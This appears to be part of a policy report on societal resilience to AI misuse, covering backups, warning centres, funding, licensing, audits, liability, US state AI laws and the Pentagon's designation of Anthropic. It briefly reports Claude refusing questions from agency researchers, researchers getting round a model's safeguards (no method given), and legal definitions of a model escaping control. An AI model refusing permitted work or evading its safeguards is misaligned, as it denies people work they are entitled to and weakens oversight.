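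Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different systems because it adds complexity and the possibility of mistakes in maintenance. Suppose a town replaces two identical systems with two different ones, which cuts b from 0.2 to 0.05. If its two technicians struggle to maintain both and each system's chance of failing rises from 10% to 15%, the chance of losing both increases from 2.6% to 2.8%, despite the money spent on the change. A small organisation may do better with one computer system it can run well and a simple fallback that shares almost nothing with it, such as radios and printed contact lists.

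Manual fallbacks reduce both the harm from an attack and an AI supplier's control over the organizations that depend on it, which is unusual among measures against AI misuse. A water company that can run manually for a month without its AI supplier is in a much better position to refuse a bad contract or a demand for its customers' data than one that would have to shut off the water.

### Warnings, clinics and volunteers

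Jackson describes a problem that no company can solve with its own backups. A company may hesitate to spend on protection if an attack can still reach it through a careless supplier or customer. If every company reasons this way, they all stay exposed. Companies can partly solve the problem by acting together, and the most established way is through an information sharing and analysis centre. When a bank sees a new attack, it tells its industry's centre, which removes details that would identify the bank and warns the other members.

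The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, is the largest American centre for sharing warnings of cyberattacks among state and local governments. It had about 18,000 members, including school districts and small towns. In March 2025, the federal government cut about $10 million a year in funding for the ISAC and a sister centre for elections, and at the end of September it stopped funding the ISAC altogether. The ISAC then began charging for membership. The poorest towns were the most likely to leave, and they also had the fewest other ways to learn about an attack. Fees gave the ISAC some independence from Washington but made its warnings less complete, because towns that leave also stop reporting what they see.

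Local organisations need to be able to act on the warnings they receive, and cybersecurity clinics can help them do so. In these clinics, university students examine the systems of a local charity, health clinic or town under the supervision of experienced staff, usually for free. Google's charitable arm has committed more than $25 million to American cybersecurity clinics, in grants of up to $1 million each. The clinics suit tasks such as setting up backups and checking passwords, but are much less suited to emergencies, because students go home in the summer and one clinic can help only a few dozen organisations a year.

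Volunteer reserves are meant for emergencies. Estonia formed a cyber unit within its volunteer Defence League after cyberattacks on its government and banks in 2007, and several American states have reserves of their own. Michigan's volunteers could at first deploy only after the governor declared a state of emergency, which few attacks on a single town would justify. A 2017 law removed that requirement. A large attack could still leave a reserve short of people, because many volunteers also work for the hospitals and companies it would hit, and their employers would need them at the same time.

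There is more evidence about how much of this work organisations do than about what it achieves. Clinics can count their clients and sharing centres can count their warnings, but these counts don't show how many attacks the services stopped. A better test would compare how long similar towns with and without the service took to restore their systems after an attack.

### Laboratories, wastewater and stockpiles

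Communities need the local capacity to detect a biological attack before they can respond to it. Many pathogens leave traces in the sewage of infected people, sometimes before those people see a doctor, so a laboratory can detect an outbreak in a whole city from one wastewater sample. Since 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater monitoring system that takes samples from well over 1,000 sites. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the system's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

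Most of this testing looks for particular known pathogens, so it could miss an engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in the sample. SecureBio, which also tests AI models for biological risks, has been piloting the method on wastewater and nasal swabs, and received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 to expand it. SecureBio argues that the world will soon need defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards, since AI's biological capabilities may grow as quickly as its hacking abilities have.

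Wastewater testing can cover a large population with little intrusion. A sample from a treatment plant contains waste from thousands of people, so officials can detect a pathogen in the city without learning who has it. Testing becomes more intrusive if they sample a single building or test for drugs as well as diseases. A law could set a minimum number of households per sample and limit testing to pathogens, with any exceptions expiring when the outbreak ends.

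Detection would achieve little without supplies. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks a severe pandemic would require. Governments had used much of the supply in an earlier pandemic and had not replaced it. A single national store can also run out for everyone at once, and a president can favour some states over others when handing out what is left. Local stores avoid both problems, but a county that never has an outbreak will have paid for masks that expire on the shelf. Hospitals can reduce the waste by holding several months of ordinary supplies and using the oldest first. This works for masks and gloves, but not for a drug needed only after an attack.

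### Who pays for resilience

Government funding for this work has mostly been small or unstable. In 2024, AISI, which has a societal resilience team, launched an £8.5 million grant programme for research on making society safer as AI spreads. The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. A grant of that size can fund a study of how a hospital should respond to an attack, but not the equipment the hospital would need. RAND (2026) has called for resilience to be the central goal of AI policy, but most budgets are far from reflecting that priority.

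AI companies and their foundations now have far more to spend. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads resilience work at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological defence, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and curing diseases over the coming years, but has not said how it will divide the money.

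The OpenAI Foundation's assets are much larger than its grants so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives their value at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held, although shares are harder to spend than cash. The pace has since increased. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says that the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and had paid out hundreds of millions. These totals cover all of its programmes.

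OpenAI itself promised another $1 billion in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. It will subsidise access to its security tools, training and technical support, starting with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits, which the earlier access programmes tended to miss. But if thousands of these organisations adopt the same tools, a fault in those tools could cause failures in water, power and banking at the same time. OpenAI could reduce this danger by giving part of the subsidy as cash that recipients may spend on other companies' products or on staff.

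Organisations that share a funder can also fail together. If the OpenAI Foundation pays for a country's early-warning laboratory, model testers and cybersecurity charities, a fall in OpenAI's share price could weaken all of them in the same year. These organisations might also hesitate to criticise the company. SecureBio takes the Foundation's money and evaluates OpenAI's models. It says both sides agreed that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models. That promise is useful, but outsiders will find it easier to believe if SecureBio keeps publishing unwelcome results and no single donor provides most of its budget.

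Philanthropic funding could grow large enough to affect public policy. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) puts the philanthropic money linked to OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at almost $300 billion, over three times the wealth of the Gates Foundation. Bill Gates and other billionaires changed global health policy and American politics with much less. Anthropic says that its fund won't make political donations, and American law forbids OpenAI's foundation from making them. But a donor can still influence policy by deciding which defences a city gets, for example by funding air filters and not independent inspectors.

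It would be better for AI companies to pay into a fund whose board they don't choose, or for governments to tax them and spend the money through ordinary budgets, than to limit the companies' influence by refusing their money, which would leave hospitals and water companies less protected. A tax has a firmer democratic basis, but a legislature can cut the budget the following year. A mixture of taxes, fees and donations would be harder for any single funder to control or cut off.

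### Polycentric governance

No single authority directs the centres, clinics, laboratories and foundations described above, which some political scientists regard as an advantage. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying such polycentric governance. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge the many small police forces in American cities, but Ostrom and her colleagues found that small forces usually patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But expensive shared services such as crime laboratories did benefit from scale.

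There are two main arguments for having many centres defend against AI misuse. They can try different defences and copy those that work, and an official or company that captures one centre doesn't control the rest. Road safety improved without any one body designing all the changes. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Carmakers added seat belts and crumple zones, police enforced speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving changed. But society had decades to learn, and each crash killed only a few people.

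Polycentric governance also fails in predictable ways. When a water company, its software supplier, the county and a federal agency all share responsibility for responding to an attack, each may expect another to act. Quality is uneven, since a rich city can hire specialists while the next town relies on one part-time technician. Organisations repeat one another's work. A service such as early warning may go unfunded even when everyone agrees it is valuable, because those who don't pay for it also benefit.

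Merging small utilities into one shared system can reduce the average number of breaches, a benefit that supporters of polycentric governance sometimes understate, but it also makes the utilities fail together. Suppose 50 small water companies each have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, five will be breached each year. If they move to one well-defended shared system with a 5% chance of a breach, the average falls to 2.5 companies a year, but each breach, about once every 20 years, hits all 50. No company nearby can then send staff and water tankers, as the other 45 could when only five failed.

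Whether the companies should share a system depends on how bad a simultaneous failure would be. They should probably share billing systems, because customers can pay a month late. They should keep the controls for pumps and chemical dosing separate, or at least able to run separately, because a region can't go without clean water for long.

### What the centre should supply

Local bodies can't provide everything themselves. A town that sees a strange attack can't tell whether 30 others have seen it too. It can't easily judge which security products work, and if it is poor it can't pay for them. A national body can supply this information and money without telling the town how to run its water system, if it designs the support carefully.

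| What the centre supplies | Why towns can't do it alone | How control stays local |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Each town sees only its own attacks | Each town decides how to respond |
| Standards and tests | Testing products takes rare skills | The standard sets a result and leaves the method open |
| Money | Poor towns have the least to spend | A published formula sets each town's share |
| Rare equipment and specialists | Most towns would seldom use them | They come when a town asks |

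Warnings are the easiest of these to turn into commands. A centre that publishes a list of malicious web addresses lets its readers decide whether to block them. If it instead makes 10,000 networks block them automatically, it acts much faster, but a mistake could cut off a hospital's supplier on all of those networks, and a government could add a critic's website to the list. A reasonable compromise is to let each network choose whether to block automatically, send new entries to a small group first, keep a public record of additions, and allow anyone to switch an entry off.

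A standard can require a result without choosing a product. For example, a rule could require every hospital to prove in a yearly test that it can restore its records within 24 hours, but let each hospital decide how. Requiring every hospital to buy one approved backup service would be simpler to check, but it would give them all the same weak point and give the supplier a monopoly.

The American grant programme for state and local cybersecurity is a useful model for funding local capacity. In 2021, Congress provided $1 billion over four years. States had to write a plan and pass at least 80% of their grant on to local governments, with a quarter of it going to rural areas. This gave towns federal money without putting federal managers in charge. The programme's weakness was that it depended on Congress. The amount on offer fell from about $375 million in 2023 to about $92 million in 2025,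 and a town can't keep a security specialist on a grant that shrinks by three quarters. Longer grants with a guaranteed minimum would be more useful than larger ones that may disappear.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the gaps, so before an attack each region could name one body that must respond to each kind of failure and another that takes over if the first can't. Jackson wants emergency managers to practise for AI incidents with the companies they would need to call, and to prepare for losing their own communications. An exercise would quickly show whether two agencies each thought the other was in charge.

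### Poorer countries

A strategy that relies on resilience is hardest to carry out in poorer countries, because many of the defences need hospitals, engineers, reliable power and trusted institutions, which take decades to develop. If rich countries become good at surviving attacks, that doesn't make it safe to publish a dangerous model worldwide.

Costa Rica, a middle-income country with better public services than many, shows how serious the problem can be. In April 2022, a criminal group called Conti attacked its finance ministry and then other public bodies. Tax and customs systems went offline, and traders had to use paper forms. At the end of May, another group attacked the public health service. Doctors returned to paper records, and patients missed thousands of appointments. Paper kept both services running, but slowly. Neither group needed the AI models that appeared a few years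 later. Governments and companies abroad sent help, and the United States later promised $25 million to strengthen the country's defences.

Poor countries can easily copy some defences, such as free software for screening DNA orders or making backups. Buying security from a foreign company is also easy, but it creates dependence. A company that runs the security of a country's banks and power grid can raise its prices, see sensitive data or leave when its own government tells it to. OpenAI planned to extend its $1 billion programme to partner countries, which could help a great deal but would also let a company in San Francisco decide which countries came first.

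The third kind of defence, trained people and working institutions, is the slowest to build and the hardest for foreigners to take away. Donors who want to help without gaining control could fund local technicians' salaries and training for ten years, support regional response teams that several countries govern together, and insist on contracts that let a country change suppliers and keep its data. A small country might need a specialist in power-grid attacks only once in several years, so it makes sense to share one through a regional team.

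Local capacity in poorer countries also protects everyone else. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of Covid in their own laboratories, and South Africa reported it promptly. Within days, Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. A country that expects to lose tourists and trade has a reason to report the next outbreak late, however good its laboratories are. Rich countries could reduce that incentive by promising in advance to compensate any country that reports an outbreak early, and to send it vaccines and equipment first.

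## Setting rules for developers through licences, audits and liability

A hospital that prepares for AI-enabled cyberattacks pays to protect itself from the misuse of models that others built. Governments can shift some of that burden to developers by requiring licences, ordering audits, or letting injured people sue. All three give developers a reason to take care, but they differ in who decides whether a developer has been careful enough, when they decide, and on what evidence.

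| | Licence | Audit | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An official or board | An outside inspector, and then whoever acts on the report | A judge or jury |
| When? | Before development or release | At set intervals | After someone suffers harm |
| On what evidence? | Tests that try to predict harm | The company's records, staff and systems | What happened |
| Who can challenge it? | The developer, if the law allows an appeal | The company, and outsiders if they can read the report | Either side, on appeal |

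### Licences and mistaken refusals

Of licences, audits and liability, only licences let an authority block a catastrophic release in advance. They also give officials the most power, since officials can block a model that has harmed nobody. This power is why Howard fears an all-powerful licensing board.

Officials would have to rely on imperfect tests. If 2 of every 100 new models were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would lead officials to refuse about seven licences, five of them by mistake. Those mistakes may be worth accepting to block models that could help start a pandemic, but not to block models that could write better phishing emails.

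Officials also have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from refusing a harmless one. Everyone will know if a model they approved is later used to help kill people, but few people will notice the products that were never built because they refused a harmless model. A right of appeal would correct some of these refusals. A deadline for each decision would also help, because an official can otherwise block a model by not replying.

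### Whom to sue

Buterin prefers liability partly because detailed rules go out of date. He points to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers began to spend more on running models relative to training them. Liability doesn't depend on a training-cost threshold, because it makes people pay for the damage they cause.

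Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide exactly what the AI does. One objection is that many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. He replies that the average customer of an AI company can pay and will prefer products that don't expose it to lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to make their models safer. This is a good argument about careless businesses, but liability does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or never be caught.

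Deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service, usually have more money than their users and can cut off dangerous ones. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no deployer to sue. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. But open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months, so an attacker can often avoid deployers without giving up much capability.

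Developers are also harder to hold responsible for open-weight models, since a user may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. Buterin's general principle is a "tax" on control, under which people may build things they don't control but must use part of any control they keep for the public's purposes. This could encourage developers to publish their models' weights to avoid the tax. With most models that would disperse power, but it would be a terrible incentive for the developer of a model that matched an expert virologist.

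Buterin suggests making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But the owner is also a victim of the attack. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have thousands of reported flaws to fix, so a hospital may have no patch to install. It would be fairer to limit this liability to well-funded owners who ignored an available patch for, say, 60 days.

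### Why lawsuits work badly for the largest harms

A company can't lose more than it has. If a developer with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because bankruptcy ends its obligations. A $5 million safeguard that removed the danger would leave society $95 million better off but the company $4 million worse off.

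It can also be hard to prove what caused the harm. An attacker may have used three models, a textbook and advice from a friend, and the companies may have deleted the conversations. A legislature could require a company that lacked basic safeguards to prove that its model didn't contribute. But companies would then have a reason to keep records of everyone's conversations in case they needed them in court.

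Compensation is inadequate for some very large harms, because it can't help people who have died and no company could pay for a pandemic. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages when a developer causes a smaller harm but also risked a catastrophe. This would make developers pay for some of that risk while they were still solvent, though a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that hadn't happened.

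Militaries mostly escape liability. Buterin thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and expects safety laws to exempt a government's forces and the companies that work closely with them. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued, and it hasn't agreed to claims over wartime combat.

### What insurance can add

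Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem of insolvency. If the developer in the example had to buy $2 billion of cover, the insurer would pay out $20 million on average and charge at least that much. The $5 million safeguard would then pay for itself through a lower premium. An insurer could also inspect the company and demand better security before covering it, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers.

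Several competing insurers would spread the power to judge developers more widely than a single licensing board would. But if only two insurers offered the compulsory cover and both turned a developer down, it would in effect be refused a licence, perhaps with no right of appeal. The law could create a public insurer of last resort and require private insurers to give reasons for refusing cover.

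Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe to base prices on. They also depend on their customers not all claiming at once, but one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week. Many policies exclude war, which could leave victims of a state-backed cyberattack without cover.

American nuclear power offers a partial model. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the owners contribute to a shared pool. This gives every owner a reason to care about the safety of the others. The law also caps what they pay, so the public bears much of the risk of the worst accidents.

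### Illinois, New York and California

American states have mostly chosen disclosure and audits over licences. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

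The Illinois act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The act therefore leaves out most fraud, and probably cyberattacks in which a criminal directs the model throughout.

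A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, follow it, and pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public. State officials can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so they may know less than the auditor.

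The audit checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework. The company chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, so a company with weak standards could pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nevertheless identifies an important change, from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that those processes work.

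New York's law also required an annual independent audit at first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. The final version omits both the audits and protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely resembles the Illinois act without its audits, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the scheme and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for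 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither law requires officials to assess the model's safety before accepting the statement.

California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and in September 2026 it added two laws on AI auditing. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit that followed one of the law's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems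 for compliance with state law must register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | Filing from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | In force from 2027 | Criteria for verifiers by 2028, auditor registry by 2029 |
| Outside audit | Required every year | Not required | Voluntary under SB 813 |
| What the public sees | Framework, risk summaries and redacted audit | Framework and risk summaries | Information about registered auditors |
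| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same | An auditor can lose its registration |
| How to contest them | In court, or at a hearing for filing offences | The same | After written notice, before removal from the registry |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned, since a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In Illinois and New York, only the state's attorney general can seek such a fine, and neither law gives injured people a new right to sue. They can still sue under ordinary liability law, and a published audit might help them prove that a company knew about a danger.

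### The European Union and the White House accord

The European Union gives officials much stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, have experts test the model, require changes, and restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it.

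The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. The court's review matters because the Commission both investigates the company and decides the penalty.

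Strong powers are useful only if officials have the staff and will to use them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that European AI rules would stay effective more through enforcement than through their technical details. Their leading concern for democratic societies was concentration of power, chosen by 55% of first-round respondents. Very few of the 29 came from industry, and the survey took place before the Commission had any of these powers.

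On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no fines for companies that break their promises. It also includes no formal way for a company to clear itself if the White House wrongly accuses it.

### What the laws let governments do

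The Illinois and New York laws both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer must therefore consider whether terrorists might use its model to kill people, but not what a federal agency might lawfully do with it. The European act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

States have limited authority over federal agencies, so Illinois and New York may have had little choice. But these rules may not cover most of the misuse that worries Amodei, in which governments use AI to seize or keep power, especially if the government also decides what is lawful. New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and academic research at its universities. These exemptions seem less dangerous, though a university's model could be as capable as a company's.

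Whistleblowers may be the best way to learn about abuses that audits miss. Illinois protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and requires large developers to accept anonymous reports. But an employee who objected to a lawful federal surveillance project would probably have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

### Whether regulation favours large companies

Critics say AI rules entrench established companies, because a compliance team costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Compliance costs of $2 million would equal 0.4% of a company's revenue if it brought in $500 million, but 20% if it brought in $10 million.

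Evidence from European privacy law partly supports the critics. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. A week later, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, which benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

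The American AI laws differ by putting most of the compliance costs on large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model in Illinois must publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. It doesn't need a published framework or an auditor, and the clause on million-dollar fines covers only large developers. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a large technology company can't avoid the rules for large developers by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

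As written, these laws therefore seem unlikely to block newcomers. There is little direct evidence of the costs, because the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. A company with $500 million in revenue can probably afford an auditor, although some investors may worry about the 90-day deadline to start complying with the audit rule once a company grows past the revenue threshold.

The thresholds protect small developers but leave gaps in safety. A company with $50 million in revenue could produce a dangerous model, and as training becomes more efficient, that model may need fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule based on what a model can do would cover it, but would also cover more small developers. Legislators could combine the two approaches by adding a few duties, such as a biology test before release, for any model above a much lower computing threshold. They could pay for the test when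 the developer is small.

Different state laws could still favour companies with many lawyers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if that rule is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits.

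Political support doesn't settle the question. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and an industry trade group opposed it. OpenAI might have wanted to burden its competitors or simply preferred one predictable standard.

The stronger risk of entrenchment may be among auditors. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 20 auditors shared that cost through their fees, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could pay far more easily than a group of five AI safety researchers. The final law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.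 Fees that rise with an auditor's income would make it easier for specialists to enter.

### Auditors paid by the companies they inspect

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much this incentive affected pollution audits of industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

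For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than AI safety. The experiment also changed several things at once, so random assignment alone might have less effect.

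Illinois has adopted only some of these protections. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can quietly replace a strict one the following year. This problem is worse because so few companies meet the law's thresholds. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

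California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work, seeking a job with a client during its audit, or assigning anyone to the audit who held a relevant post at the client in the past 12 months. Legislators removed an earlier provision that also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can therefore give a client a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Since 2002, American law has required a one-year gap in some cases where an accountant moves from auditing a listed company to a top financial post there.

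A particularly useful provision of the California law requires auditors to report any important gaps in the evidence or access they received. Illinois could add the same duty, so that readers would learn when a company's restrictions had made an audit less reliable. Illinois could also assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the fees it already collects from large developers. This would give the state more influence over the auditors, so an independent board should keep the list, and developers should be able to object to a particular auditor for a stated reason.

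### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

A government can pressure a developer without passing an AI law. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Later talks over how the military could use Claude failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

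On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, including work other companies do for it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. A supporter of the Pentagon could add that Anthropic, unlike the government, is not accountable to voters for deciding which lawful operations go ahead.

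Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the constitution. It had resolved the refusals the government cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivering it.

Anthropic won in one court and lost in another. In August, a federal judge in California struck down and permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

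In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that a supplier needn't have hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence how it behaved. The court attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before acting, finding that the failure had made no difference. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

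By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the September ruling, but the exclusion remained in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and the exclusion doesn't stop them from using Claude elsewhere.

The Pentagon was entitled to want a supplier that would accept its terms, and it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use on Pentagon work. A developer that insists on a usage limit may now lose many customers instead of one contract. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),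 from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the designation as a sign that the government is already gaining control over what AI companies may offer.

The case matters for misuse because state AI laws don't cover lawful federal activity, so a developer's contract terms may be one of the few outside limits on how agencies use its models. But these terms are a weak and unaccountable check. A company can drop them to win a contract, and another might use similar terms to obstruct a government for selfish reasons. It would be better for Congress to decide whether agencies may use AI for mass surveillance than to leave this to a negotiation between a general and a chief executive.

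Congress could also narrow the power to designate a supplier. If officials have no evidence of hostile intent, they could end their own contracts with a developer and require backup suppliers for critical missions, but they could not tell contractors to stop using its products. Except in urgent cases, officials should also have to give the developer their reasons and a chance to reply before an order takes effect. If they don't, a court should cancel the order.

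## Stopping a dangerous system in an emergency

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide. Both were available again on 1 July.

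This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Unlike an ordinary licence, which lets officials stop a model before release, an emergency power lets them stop one that people already rely on, usually in a hurry and on incomplete evidence.

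### From release to recall

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

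Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Both models were off by midnight, but older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

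More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5. He lifted the rest of the order on 30 June.

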